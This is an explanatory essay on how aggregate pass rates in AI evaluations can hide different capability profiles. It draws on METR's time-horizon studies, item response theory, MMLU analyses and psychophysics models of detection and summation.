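# Do aggregate evaluation pass rates reveal the underlying capabilities of an AI model?

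## What is a pass rate, and what is the capability behind it?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming jobs, scores its attempts and usually reports one number for the whole set. Developers use these numbers to compare models, and many have committed to using them to decide which safeguards a new model needs. But because each number combines many results, models with quite different strengths and weaknesses can get the same one. How much the number reveals about a model's abilities depends on how the evaluator combined the results and on what "ability" means.

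A pass rate is the share of scored attempts that count as successes. An attempt is one try at a task, and a task is a problem together with a rule for what counts as success. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. Suppose three models take a test of ten tasks many times. The specialist always passes the same five tasks and always fails the other five. The coin-flipper has an even chance of passing every task at every attempt. The all-or-nothing model passes all ten tasks on half of its runs and none on the rest. All three have a pass rate of 50%.

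These models share a 50% pass rate but little else. A component capability is an ability to do one part of a task, or one kind of task, that contributes to the overall result. If five of the ten tasks involve fixing faulty code and five involve searching the web, the specialist might be able to fix code but not search the web. The all-or-nothing model might have every skill the ten tasks require but fail, half the time, to start the software they all need. The coin-flipper can sometimes do each task but can't do any of them reliably. Anyone deciding whether to give work to one of these models would want to know which one they had, and they can't learn that from the pass rate.

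### The response table

Every score starts as a table with a row for each system and a column for each task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls this table a "response matrix" and treats it as the common structure under all AI evaluation. Here is such a table for the three imaginary models, with two runs each, where 1 marks a pass and 0 a failure.

| Model and run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
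|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, run 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist, run 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper, run 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-flipper, run 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing, run 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing, run 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

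After two runs, the coin-flipper seems to have mastered tasks 4 and 7 and to be hopeless at tasks 2 and 8, but this is only luck. If the evaluator stores only each model's average pass rate on each task, the coin-flipper and the all-or-nothing model become indistinguishable over many runs, because both approach 50% on every task. Averaging removes the information that distinguished them, which was which tasks each model passed in the same run.

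Real tables contain more than passes and fails. Stanford AIMS Lab also allows an entry to be a number between 0 and 1 (partial credit, or a pass rate over several samples) or to be missing. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, only 88.8% of the cells for 72 models and 1,055 problems have an entry, because older models were tested on earlier, smaller versions of the set. In tests where the AI acts over many steps, a row usually represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them, so some of the model's apparent ability belongs to the scaffold.

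An evaluator can reduce the table to a single number in three common ways, each of which gives an aggregate pass rate. The first is to average over tasks. The second is to give the model several attempts at each task and count the task as passed if any attempt succeeds; the probability of this for k attempts is called pass@k. The third is to require success at every step, which happens automatically when the steps form one long job and a single failure ruins the outcome. If runs are independent and the ten tasks are also the ten steps of one job, the three models score as follows.

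| Way of combining | Specialist | Coin-flipper | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Any success in four attempts, averaged over tasks | 50% | 94% | 94% |
| Success on all ten tasks in one run | 0% | 0.1% | 50% |

Four independent 50% chances all fail one time in sixteen, so at least one succeeds about 94% of the time. Ten such chances all succeed one time in 1,024. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only when success at one step is independent of success at the others, so it doesn't apply to the all-or-nothing model, whose successes come in blocks.

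Even a plain average requires the evaluator to decide how much each task counts. If sixteen of a test's tasks are near-copies of one another, a model that can do that kind of task gets credit for it sixteen times. One remedy is to weight each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so that the sixteen together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

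### The psychometric function

So far the ten tasks have had no order. Psychologists who study the senses have an advantage here: they can set the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of a faint pattern on a screen, and record how often an observer detects it at each strength. The curve that gives the probability of success at each level is the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, use a general form that reads, in plain letters,

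P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) F(x)

where x is the strength of the stimulus and F is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The guess rate, g, is the rate of success without the ability. When the observer has to pick one of a fixed number of answers it is usually one divided by that number, so 50% with two answers and 25% with four. The lapse rate, l, is the rate of failure despite the ability: the observer blinks, or presses the wrong key, however strong the stimulus. P therefore starts at g and levels off at 1 − l.

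The curve's two most important features are its threshold and its slope. The threshold is the stimulus strength at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, often 50%. The slope measures how sharply performance changes around that point; a steep curve goes from near-certain failure to near-certain success over a narrow range of stimulus strengths. Wichmann and Hill measure both on F instead of P, because they take F to describe the psychological mechanism of interest and regard guessing and lapsing as separate matters. This choice changes the threshold on a multiple-choice test. With four answers and no lapses, an observed pass rate of 50% corresponds to an F of only one third, and F reaches one half when the observed rate is 62.5%.

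Even rare lapses can greatly distort a fitted curve. In Wichmann and Hill's example, an observer chooses between two answers in blocks of 50 trials. At the highest stimulus strength, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last and guesses wrong, which lowers the block's score from 100% to 98%. If the analyst fits a curve that allows no lapses, that one trial cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because the curve can fit a failure at high strength only by becoming shallower everywhere. If the analyst lets l vary between 0 and 6%, the slope is 1.062, almost unchanged.

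AI tests usually plot success against task difficulty, whereas psychologists plot it against stimulus strength, so the AI curve falls as x increases. If the specialist's five failures are also the five hardest tasks, its curve drops sharply at a threshold. The other two models have flat curves at 50%, with no threshold. A flat curve could come from a model with full mastery and a lapse rate of 50%, or equally well from a model with no lapses and only partial mastery of every task. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

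### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, publishes the most prominent threshold of this kind for AI, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which the model would succeed at a stated rate, normally 50%.

They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, which take people anything from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length (researchers estimated the length of the others). Each AI agent, meaning a model with its scaffold, then made about eight attempts at each task. Where a task gave a continuous score, Kwa and his co-authors turned it into a pass or a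 fail with a cut-off meant to represent human performance. Finally they fitted, for each agent, the curve

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

in which t is the length of the task, β sets the slope, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that equals one half at z = 0. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Among the models they measured, released between 2019 and 2025, the horizons ran from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

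The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, the odds of success must be four to one, so the 80% horizon is h divided by e^(1.386/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.86, a slope so shallow that a model still has a 36% chance of success on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon. The formula also has no g or l, so its success rate approaches 100% for very short tasks and 0% for very long ones, although at least one of the short tasks was a multiple-choice question with four options.

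METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current figures, addresses two common misreadings. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works alone for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do the problems in parallel. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

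Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the most exact definition of a time horizon. They define an AI's success curve as its average probability of success on tasks of length t drawn from a specified distribution, and its horizon for a success rate q as the length at which the curve equals q. They stress that the horizon is a statistical estimate that better methods can improve, and they reject METR's assumption that difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of human time. Because the curve averages over all tasks of a given length, a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could come from a model that reliably solves half of them and fails the rest, or from one that has a 50% chance on each.

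METR says the truth lies "somewhere in between", and gives figures for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% was closer to the specialist's than to the coin-flipper's. With six attempts per task, which is METR's current practice, a pure coin-flipper would get six identical results on only about 3% of tasks (one in 32), compared with the two thirds METR reports for GPT-5.

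A horizon may reveal little about the process that produces success. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method, which uses a logistic curve, to a public collection of mathematical programming problems, and also fitted a curve in which success decays exponentially with human solving time. The two curves reflect different ideas of how models fail as problems get harder, yet they produced very similar rankings of the models and horizons of comparable size. It seems right to conclude, as the paper does, that such horizons summarize success against difficulty on one benchmark, and that the logistic curve is a convenience rather than a description of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

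### What it could mean to have a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin show in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* why few people consistently equate a capability with observed performance. On that view, which is the simplest, a model can do arithmetic to the extent that it gets sums right. But a program that picks its words at random will sometimes give the correct answer, whatever the question, and nobody would say it has the ability to answer. Steady success can mislead too. Earlier researchers found that BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using crude rules, such as treating a conclusion as valid when it shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when they wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer. Performance can also understate ability, since a change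 of prompt can raise a model's scores while the model itself stays the same.

They propose a conditional definition, in which a model is able to do something if there are some conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, a set of tools) under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. To avoid any claim about minds, they say that a model is trying to add when aiming at addition is the best explanation of its output. They also offer a behavioural test for this. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it was adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to reply 57 to everything would fail the first half of the test.

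An evaluator who follows this account discards outputs that were not attempts before computing a success rate, which can change the result substantially. If a model answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 40, its pass rate is 50%, but its success rate when it tries is 83%. Harding and Sharadin caution that the evidence weakens as the evaluator discards more outputs. On this account, the three imaginary models differ in ability despite having the same score. If the all-or-nothing model's bad runs are refusals, it has all ten abilities. The specialist has five, and the coin-flipper has none on any ordinary standard of reliability. Harding and Sharadin allow the standard to vary, though, and note that for some harmful behaviours a single success may be cause for concern.

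The behavioural test has limits that its inventors admit. It cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and for a skill like translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves nothing to hold fixed. The words "some conditions" create a more practical difficulty. The definition depends on the best row of the response table that a model could achieve under any prompt and any scaffold, but an evaluator has only the rows that someone has tested. One reliable row establishes an ability, but even a hundred poor rows do not establish its absence, so negative results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do.

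Another meaning of capability comes from psychological testing, where it is a latent quantity, a number that can't be observed directly, so the analyst infers it from the pattern of passes and failures. Item response theory is the family of statistical models used for this. In its simplest version, the probability that a test-taker passes task i is σ(θ − b_i), where θ is the test-taker's ability and b_i is the task's difficulty, and the analyst estimates both from the response table. METR's formula has the same form but measures difficulty by how long the task takes humans. To compare the two approaches, *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results alone, using a version of the model in which some tasks separate strong from weak systems better than others. The estimates tracked human completion time, which is measured independently of the AI results. The logarithm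 of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in estimated difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty went with about 2.26 times as much human time.

However, a latent quantity is only as good as the model that defines it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates several abilities at once, which requires a rule for how they combine on a task that needs more than one. Strength in one ability might make up for weakness in another, or the weakest ability might decide the outcome. In the paper's simulations, the error in recovering one ability fell from 0.42 to 0.26 on a logarithmic scale as the model moved from the first rule towards the second.

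It is tempting to avoid all this by reporting the plain score and leaving theory to others. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that there is no such escape: anyone who reads a benchmark score as a sign of ability has already taken on some theory of what ability is and of how a test brings it out. The usual practice of averaging correct answers is, on their analysis, an application of classical test theory, an early twentieth-century account in which

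observed score = true score + error

and the error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. Averaging also counts every question as equally informative. One might reply that a score merely records what happened, and for the sentence "this model passed 50 of these 100 questions" the reply is fair. It fails as soon as anyone uses the figure to predict the next hundred questions, or to say that one model is abler than another.

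Jo and Wilson think the classical assumption about error is false for language models, because small changes in wording shift their answers in systematic ways. They therefore add a term for the effect of wording. If the wordings are not independent draws from the ways people might naturally ask, the true score is then no longer identifiable, which means that no amount of such data could determine it uniquely. An observed 70% could come from a true 70% and neutral wording, or from a true 60% and wording that helps by ten points. Jo and Wilson propose asking each question in many natural rewordings, on the further assumption that the effects of wording cancel out across them.

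Jo and Wilson tested how much wording matters on seven small open models and eight tasks from two benchmarks. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically different result from the rewordings, by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, the largest gap was 8 points. All of these models are now old, and the smaller gaps in the stronger ones suggest that the problem shrinks as models improve. Jo and Wilson expect this, since a model whose results vary less with wording needs fewer rewordings for an equally good estimate. But adding more questions in the same style would not remove the bias, because the wording would affect the new questions in the same way.

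## What does an average over different tasks hide?

Asking every question in many wordings would not help if the questions call for different abilities. Suppose a model's 50% threshold is 10 minutes for web research and 1,000 minutes for bug fixes. The slope β in METR's formula is 2 for both kinds of task, so the success rate on tasks of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)²), where h is the threshold. An evaluator who doesn't distinguish the two kinds collects equal numbers of each at every length and reports the average.

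| Task length (minutes) | Web research | Bug fixes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 30 | 10% | 100% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 92% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |

The average crosses 50% at 100 minutes, a length at which the model fails almost all the web research and completes almost all the bug fixes. Because the average is nearly flat between 30 and 300 minutes, the crossing point also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. For the same model, it is 22 minutes if web research makes up 60% of the tasks and 447 minutes if it makes up 40%. A rise in the crossing point doesn't show which kind of task the model improved on, because the crossing point doubles to 200 minutes whether the web-research threshold goes from 10 minutes to 40 or the bug-fix threshold goes from 1,000 minutes to 4,000.

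A hundredfold gap between two kinds of work is plausible. In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of its method, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon study, says that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models process images poorly. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's headline figure covers only software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizons for those fields probably differ by less.

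The mix of tasks still affects METR's time horizons. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. For models since 2023, the estimated time for the best horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

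### Why averaging flattens a curve

In the example, the success rate on each kind of task falls from 80% to 20% as the task length increases fourfold. The average falls by the same amount over a 150-fold increase, from about 8 minutes to about 1,200. It falls more gradually only because the two drops happen at different task lengths.

The same thing happens when difficulty varies continuously, and we can derive the size of the effect. In the simplest item response model, an AI model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability σ(θ − b), where θ and b are measured in logits (units of log-odds). The AI model has a 73% chance of success if its ability exceeds the task's difficulty by one logit, and an 80% chance if it exceeds it by 1.4 logits. Suppose difficulty is normally distributed across tasks, with mean m and standard deviation s.

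The first step is to replace the logistic curve σ(x) with the normal curve Φ(cx), where c = √(π/8). The two have the same slope at the centre and never differ by more than two percentage points. The advantage of Φ(cx) is that it has a simple meaning: it is the probability that a random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, falls below cx. One can therefore picture an attempt as a contest between the model's advantage and some random noise. Variation in difficulty adds a second source of noise, with standard deviation cs. The variances of independent sources add, so the total noise has standard deviation √(1 + c²s²), which is √(1 + πs²/8). Dividing by this and returning to the logistic curve gives

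average success rate ≈ σ((θ − m) / √(1 + πs²/8))

Averaging keeps the curve's centre but multiplies its slope by 1/√(1 + πs²/8), which is 0.62 when s = 2. A model has an 80% chance of passing a task of mean difficulty if its ability is 1.4 logits above that difficulty, but to average 80% over all the tasks, its ability must be about 2.2 logits above it. This is because a model with an 80% chance on a task of mean difficulty can gain at most 20 points on easier tasks but lose up to 80 on harder ones. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so variation in difficulty doesn't change the average.

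A shallow curve can therefore come from differences between tasks, like those in GPT-5's results, as well as from unreliability on each task. Such differences are common. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs, calculated that an AI's repeated runs at a task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time if every attempt were independent and its chance of success depended only on the task's length. In the data, this happened 83% of the time, so much of the shallowness of METR's curves must come from differences between tasks of the same length.

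They also found that for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken hardly predicts how difficult the task is for AIs. By their estimate, a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain.

Psychologists ran into this problem long before AI evaluation existed. Suppose fifty rats each go overnight from never finding the food in a maze to always finding it, but on different days. The group average climbs smoothly for weeks, even though no rat improved gradually. In 1956 the psychologist William Estes explained that the shape of a group's average learning curve does not determine the shape of the individual curves behind it. Straight lines do average to a straight line, but if learners approach a ceiling exponentially at different rates,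 their average is not exponential. Estes still saw a use for averages, because a theory of how individuals learn implies a particular average curve, and the data can contradict it.

### Typical and marginal horizons

A reader might take METR's 80% horizon to describe either a typical task of that length or one picked at random. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, shows how much the two readings can differ. To make its forecasts, the post refits METR's data with a Bayesian version of item response theory. In this version, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human plus some random variation, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty.

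The departures were large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was about as hard as an ordinary task 4.7 times longer, and a task two standard deviations harder was about as hard as one 23 times longer. The author then defined two 80% horizons. The typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a randomly chosen task of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21.1 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes, while METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. The author believed METR had computed roughly the typical horizon, and so concluded that its 80% figures overstated what models could do by about a factor of ten.

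Kwa replied that METR's method comes closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so unusually hard one-hour tasks lower the curve and unusually easy ones raise it. METR never calculates an average difficulty for one-hour tasks. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed, and added that when a statistical model has no term for the spread in difficulty, that spread affects the shape of the fitted curve. The author doubted that a fit could capture the marginal horizon without explicitly averaging over difficulty, but conceded that the claim that METR computes the typical horizon was wrong.

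Kwa and Barry seem to have the stronger argument. By the derivation above, a curve fitted to pooled attempts should have the flattened slope, which is the correct one for calculating the marginal horizon. But this doesn't explain why the post's marginal figures are so much lower than METR's. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared the post's typical horizon of 110 minutes and marginal horizon of 5 minutes with METR's own figure of 42 minutes. Barry had built a Bayesian model that also computes marginal horizons, and its 80% figures for recent AIs were about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that the post treated errors in researchers' estimates of task length as real differences in difficulty.

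For a typical 80% horizon of 110 minutes and a spread of 4.7 times per standard deviation, the flattening formula gives a marginal horizon of roughly 46 to 66 minutes if the 50% horizon is between 200 and 500 minutes. That is close to METR's 42 minutes and far above the post's 5, so a spread of this size can't by itself explain the post's figure. A likelier cause is that the post's model also lets tasks differ in how well they separate strong AIs from weak ones. On a task that separates them badly, even a very able AI has a success rate not far above 50%, and a modest number of such tasks can keep the average below 80% until the tasks become very short.

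### How far the choice of curve moves the number

In March 2026, METR published Barry's tests of how much its results depend on such modelling choices. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon of about 12 hours was the closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure, which makes it the most sensitive to the choice of curve. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow and so raised recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20%.

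METR's curve has no lapse rate, but AIs occasionally fail very short tasks. As with the observer who blinked in Wichmann and Hill's example, the fit can account for these failures only by making the whole curve shallower. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, so the shallower curve crosses 50% later and 80% earlier than it should. To show the size of the effect, Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

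Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Barry also compared how well the curves predicted results on families of similar tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models predicted best, so an individual model's fitted slope is mostly too noisy to indicate the mixture of abilities behind its score.

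Errors in the human times also flatten the curves, for the same reason that real differences in difficulty do. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempt times were within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest had only estimates. To correct for these errors, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. He calls the result very uncertain, and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for frontier models.

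METR keeps most of its tasks private, and Barry's most revealing test was to drop the public ones. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks that involve optimising something. On four of them, Opus 4.6 had success rates between 86% and 100%, compared with between 0% and 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine. If he is right, several hours of Opus 4.6's horizon come from a particular strength in optimisation, though most readers would take the figure as a measure of general software ability.

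Overall, Barry judges that most of these choices leave the horizons inside METR's published margins of error, which are very wide. In his January note, Kwa gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 at the time as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says he has no idea whether the true value is nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. Barry thinks task selection creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

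Kwa also warns against reading the 80% horizon as a separate measurement. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the data independently. If a model improves on long tasks it used to fail, the curve becomes shallower and the model's 80% horizon can fall. Horizons at higher reliability levels are even harder to measure. Kwa thinks a 99% horizon would require about 300 very diverse tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

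METR has since widened its range of tasks. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, and the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to MIT Technology Review, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Averaging results like these with those from the coding tasks would produce another 100-minute threshold of the kind in the table above.

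### An average that leans towards one component

An average can also reflect one component more than another. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and people often read its score as a measure of general ability. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models. They split the questions into science and mathematics (STEM) and all other subjects, as MMLU's designers had, and asked which group the overall ranking of models follows more closely.

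The overall ranking agrees more closely with the ranking on non-STEM questions than with the one on STEM questions. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and the top of the ranking counts most, it scored 0.989 against the non-STEM ranking and 0.963 against the STEM ranking. About half of this gap arises because 78% of the questions are non-STEM. When Paquin and Jain cut the non-STEM questions down to the same number as the STEM ones, the non-STEM score fell to 0.976. They repeated this with 200 random selections, and the STEM score was lower than 194 of the 200 results, so a small difference between the two kinds of question probably remains.

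Of the 50 best models overall, 22% are not among the 50 best on STEM questions, but this is weak evidence that the overall score is a poor guide to choosing a model for technical work. Ranking models on a random set of the same number of questions displaces 14% of the top 50, and ranking them on a random set of whole subjects displaces 22%, so any group of subjects as small as the STEM group would apparently do the same. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that the small number of STEM questions drives much of the effect, and they do not treat it as evidence that the two abilities are separate.

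They also claim that MMLU mainly tests recall of facts rather than reasoning, but the evidence for this is thin. They admit that STEM is a rough stand-in for reasoning, since college biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of memorization, while formal logic counts as non-STEM. The nine features they measured in each question's text, such as the length of its chain of logical steps and the rarity of its words, together explain less than 4% of the variation in difficulty across the whole test.

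Paquin and Jain estimate a correlation of 0.965 between STEM and non-STEM ability across models, and for 83.5% of models the two differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Ranking most models by overall score therefore introduces little error. The score is misleading for a minority trained for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its non-STEM ability.

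Even when results on different tasks are highly correlated, their average can be misleading for purposes other than ranking models. If every model's threshold for bug fixes were exactly 100 times its threshold for web research, the two would be perfectly correlated and the pooled threshold would rank every model correctly. But it would still be ten times too long for web research and ten times too short for bug fixes.

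## What do models of human detection say about pooled thresholds?

An average over tasks combines results after each task is finished, but abilities can also combine within a task. A model might find a fault in a program by reading the code, by running it, or by combining weak hints from both, so its threshold reflects several abilities. Psychologists who study the senses have long faced the same problem, because people detect most things with several detectors at once, such as both eyes or many nerve cells that each respond to a small patch of a scene.

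The standard method for studying pooled thresholds is the summation experiment, which measures an observer's threshold for stimulus A alone, for stimulus B alone, and for both together. If the threshold for the pair is lower than for either part, the observer must have used both. Models differ on how the observer combines them. Under probability summation, separate detectors each have their own chance of success, and the observer succeeds if at least one of them does. Under additive summation, the observer adds the signals and makes one decision on the total, which can be enough even when neither signal would be alone. Inferring from a pooled success that some component could have succeeded alone is therefore valid under probability summation but not under additive summation.

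### Detectors with a fixed threshold

The traditional model of probability summation comes from high-threshold theory. *Modeling probability and additive summation for detection across multiple mechanisms* (Kingdom, Baldwin and Schmidtmann, 2015) sets out the theory's assumptions. A detector is either active or inactive. It becomes active when its input exceeds a fixed level, which is so high that noise alone almost never reaches it. If no detector is active, the observer guesses.

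Leaving guesses aside, the observer misses the stimulus only if every detector misses it, so for independent detectors the miss rates multiply. Suppose detector i has the psychometric function

1 − exp(−(x/a_i)^b)

where x is the strength of the stimulus, b is the slope, and a_i is the detector's threshold, here the strength at which it succeeds 63% of the time. This detector misses with probability exp(−(x/a_i)^b). Multiplying such terms adds their exponents, so the chance that all the detectors miss is exp(−x^b Σ a_i^(−b)). A single detector with slope b would have exactly this miss rate if its threshold were

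A = (Σ a_i^(−b))^(−1/b)

Vision researchers call this Quick pooling, after Quick's *A vector-magnitude model of contrast detection* (1974). With b = 4, four detectors with thresholds of 1 have a pooled threshold of 4^(−1/4), or 0.71. The slope stays at 4, so the pooled curve is identical to that of a single detector with a threshold of 0.71. Two detectors with thresholds of 0.84 or sixteen with thresholds of 1.41 would also produce this curve. An experimenter who measured only the pooled curve could not tell which set of detectors produced it, no matter how many trials they ran.

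The pooled threshold constrains the best detector's threshold, which can't be lower than the pooled one. For n detectors and a slope of b, it also can't be more than n^(1/b) times the pooled one. With four detectors, a slope of 4 and a pooled threshold of 0.71, the best detector's threshold must lie between 0.71 and 1. The other detectors could have almost any threshold. For example, at the same slope, two detectors with thresholds of 1 and 2 have a pooled threshold of 0.985, and losing the weaker one would raise it by only 1.5%.

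For years the formula seemed to fit human vision well, but it depends on high-threshold theory, which fails a more direct test. *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold* (Meese and Summers, 2007) explains that measured slopes for detecting faint striped patterns are typically between 3 and 4. Once a pattern covers more than a few stripes, the threshold falls roughly as the cube root or fourth root of its area. Quick pooling predicts this fall from these slopes if area is proportional to the number of detectors, and researchers took the agreement as evidence of probability summation.

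### Sensitivity and the criterion

In signal detection theory, a detector has no fixed level that noise can't reach. It gives a response of some size on every trial, and noise makes the size vary whether or not there is a stimulus. The observer says yes when the response exceeds a criterion, which the observer can raise or lower. The hit rate is the share of trials with a stimulus on which the observer says yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of trials without one on which the observer also says yes. Sensitivity is

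d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) = 1 and z(16%) = −1. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large with and without a stimulus, d′ is the distance between the average responses to stimulus and no stimulus, in standard deviations of the noise. Moving the criterion changes both rates but not d′.

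High-threshold theory corrects for guessing differently. If the observer detects the stimulus with probability p and otherwise guesses yes with probability f, the hit rate is p + (1 − p)f and the false-alarm rate is f, so p = (hit rate − f)/(1 − f). The table applies both methods to an imaginary observer with a d′ of 2, at three criterion settings.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | p under high-threshold theory |
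|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 2 | 95% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 2 | 81% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 2 | 49% |

If signal detection theory is right, the correction for guessing makes a cautious observer look half as able as a bold one with equally good eyesight. High-threshold theory also predicts that a graph of hits against false alarms will be a straight line as the observer's criterion moves, while signal detection theory predicts a curve.

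Baldwin, Schmidtmann and colleagues (2016), in *Rejecting probability summation for radial frequency patterns, not so Quick!*, ran this test with circles whose outlines bulged slightly in places. Observers rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that a circle was deformed, which gives several criteria in one session. The points followed a curve, and signal detection theory fitted significantly better for each of the three observers, whether the screen showed one circle or four. Nachmias (1981), in *On the psychometric function for contrast detection*, had found the same failure with a different method. The usual equation for the psychometric function assumes that the guess rate can change without affecting the threshold and slope, but in his experiments all three changed together.

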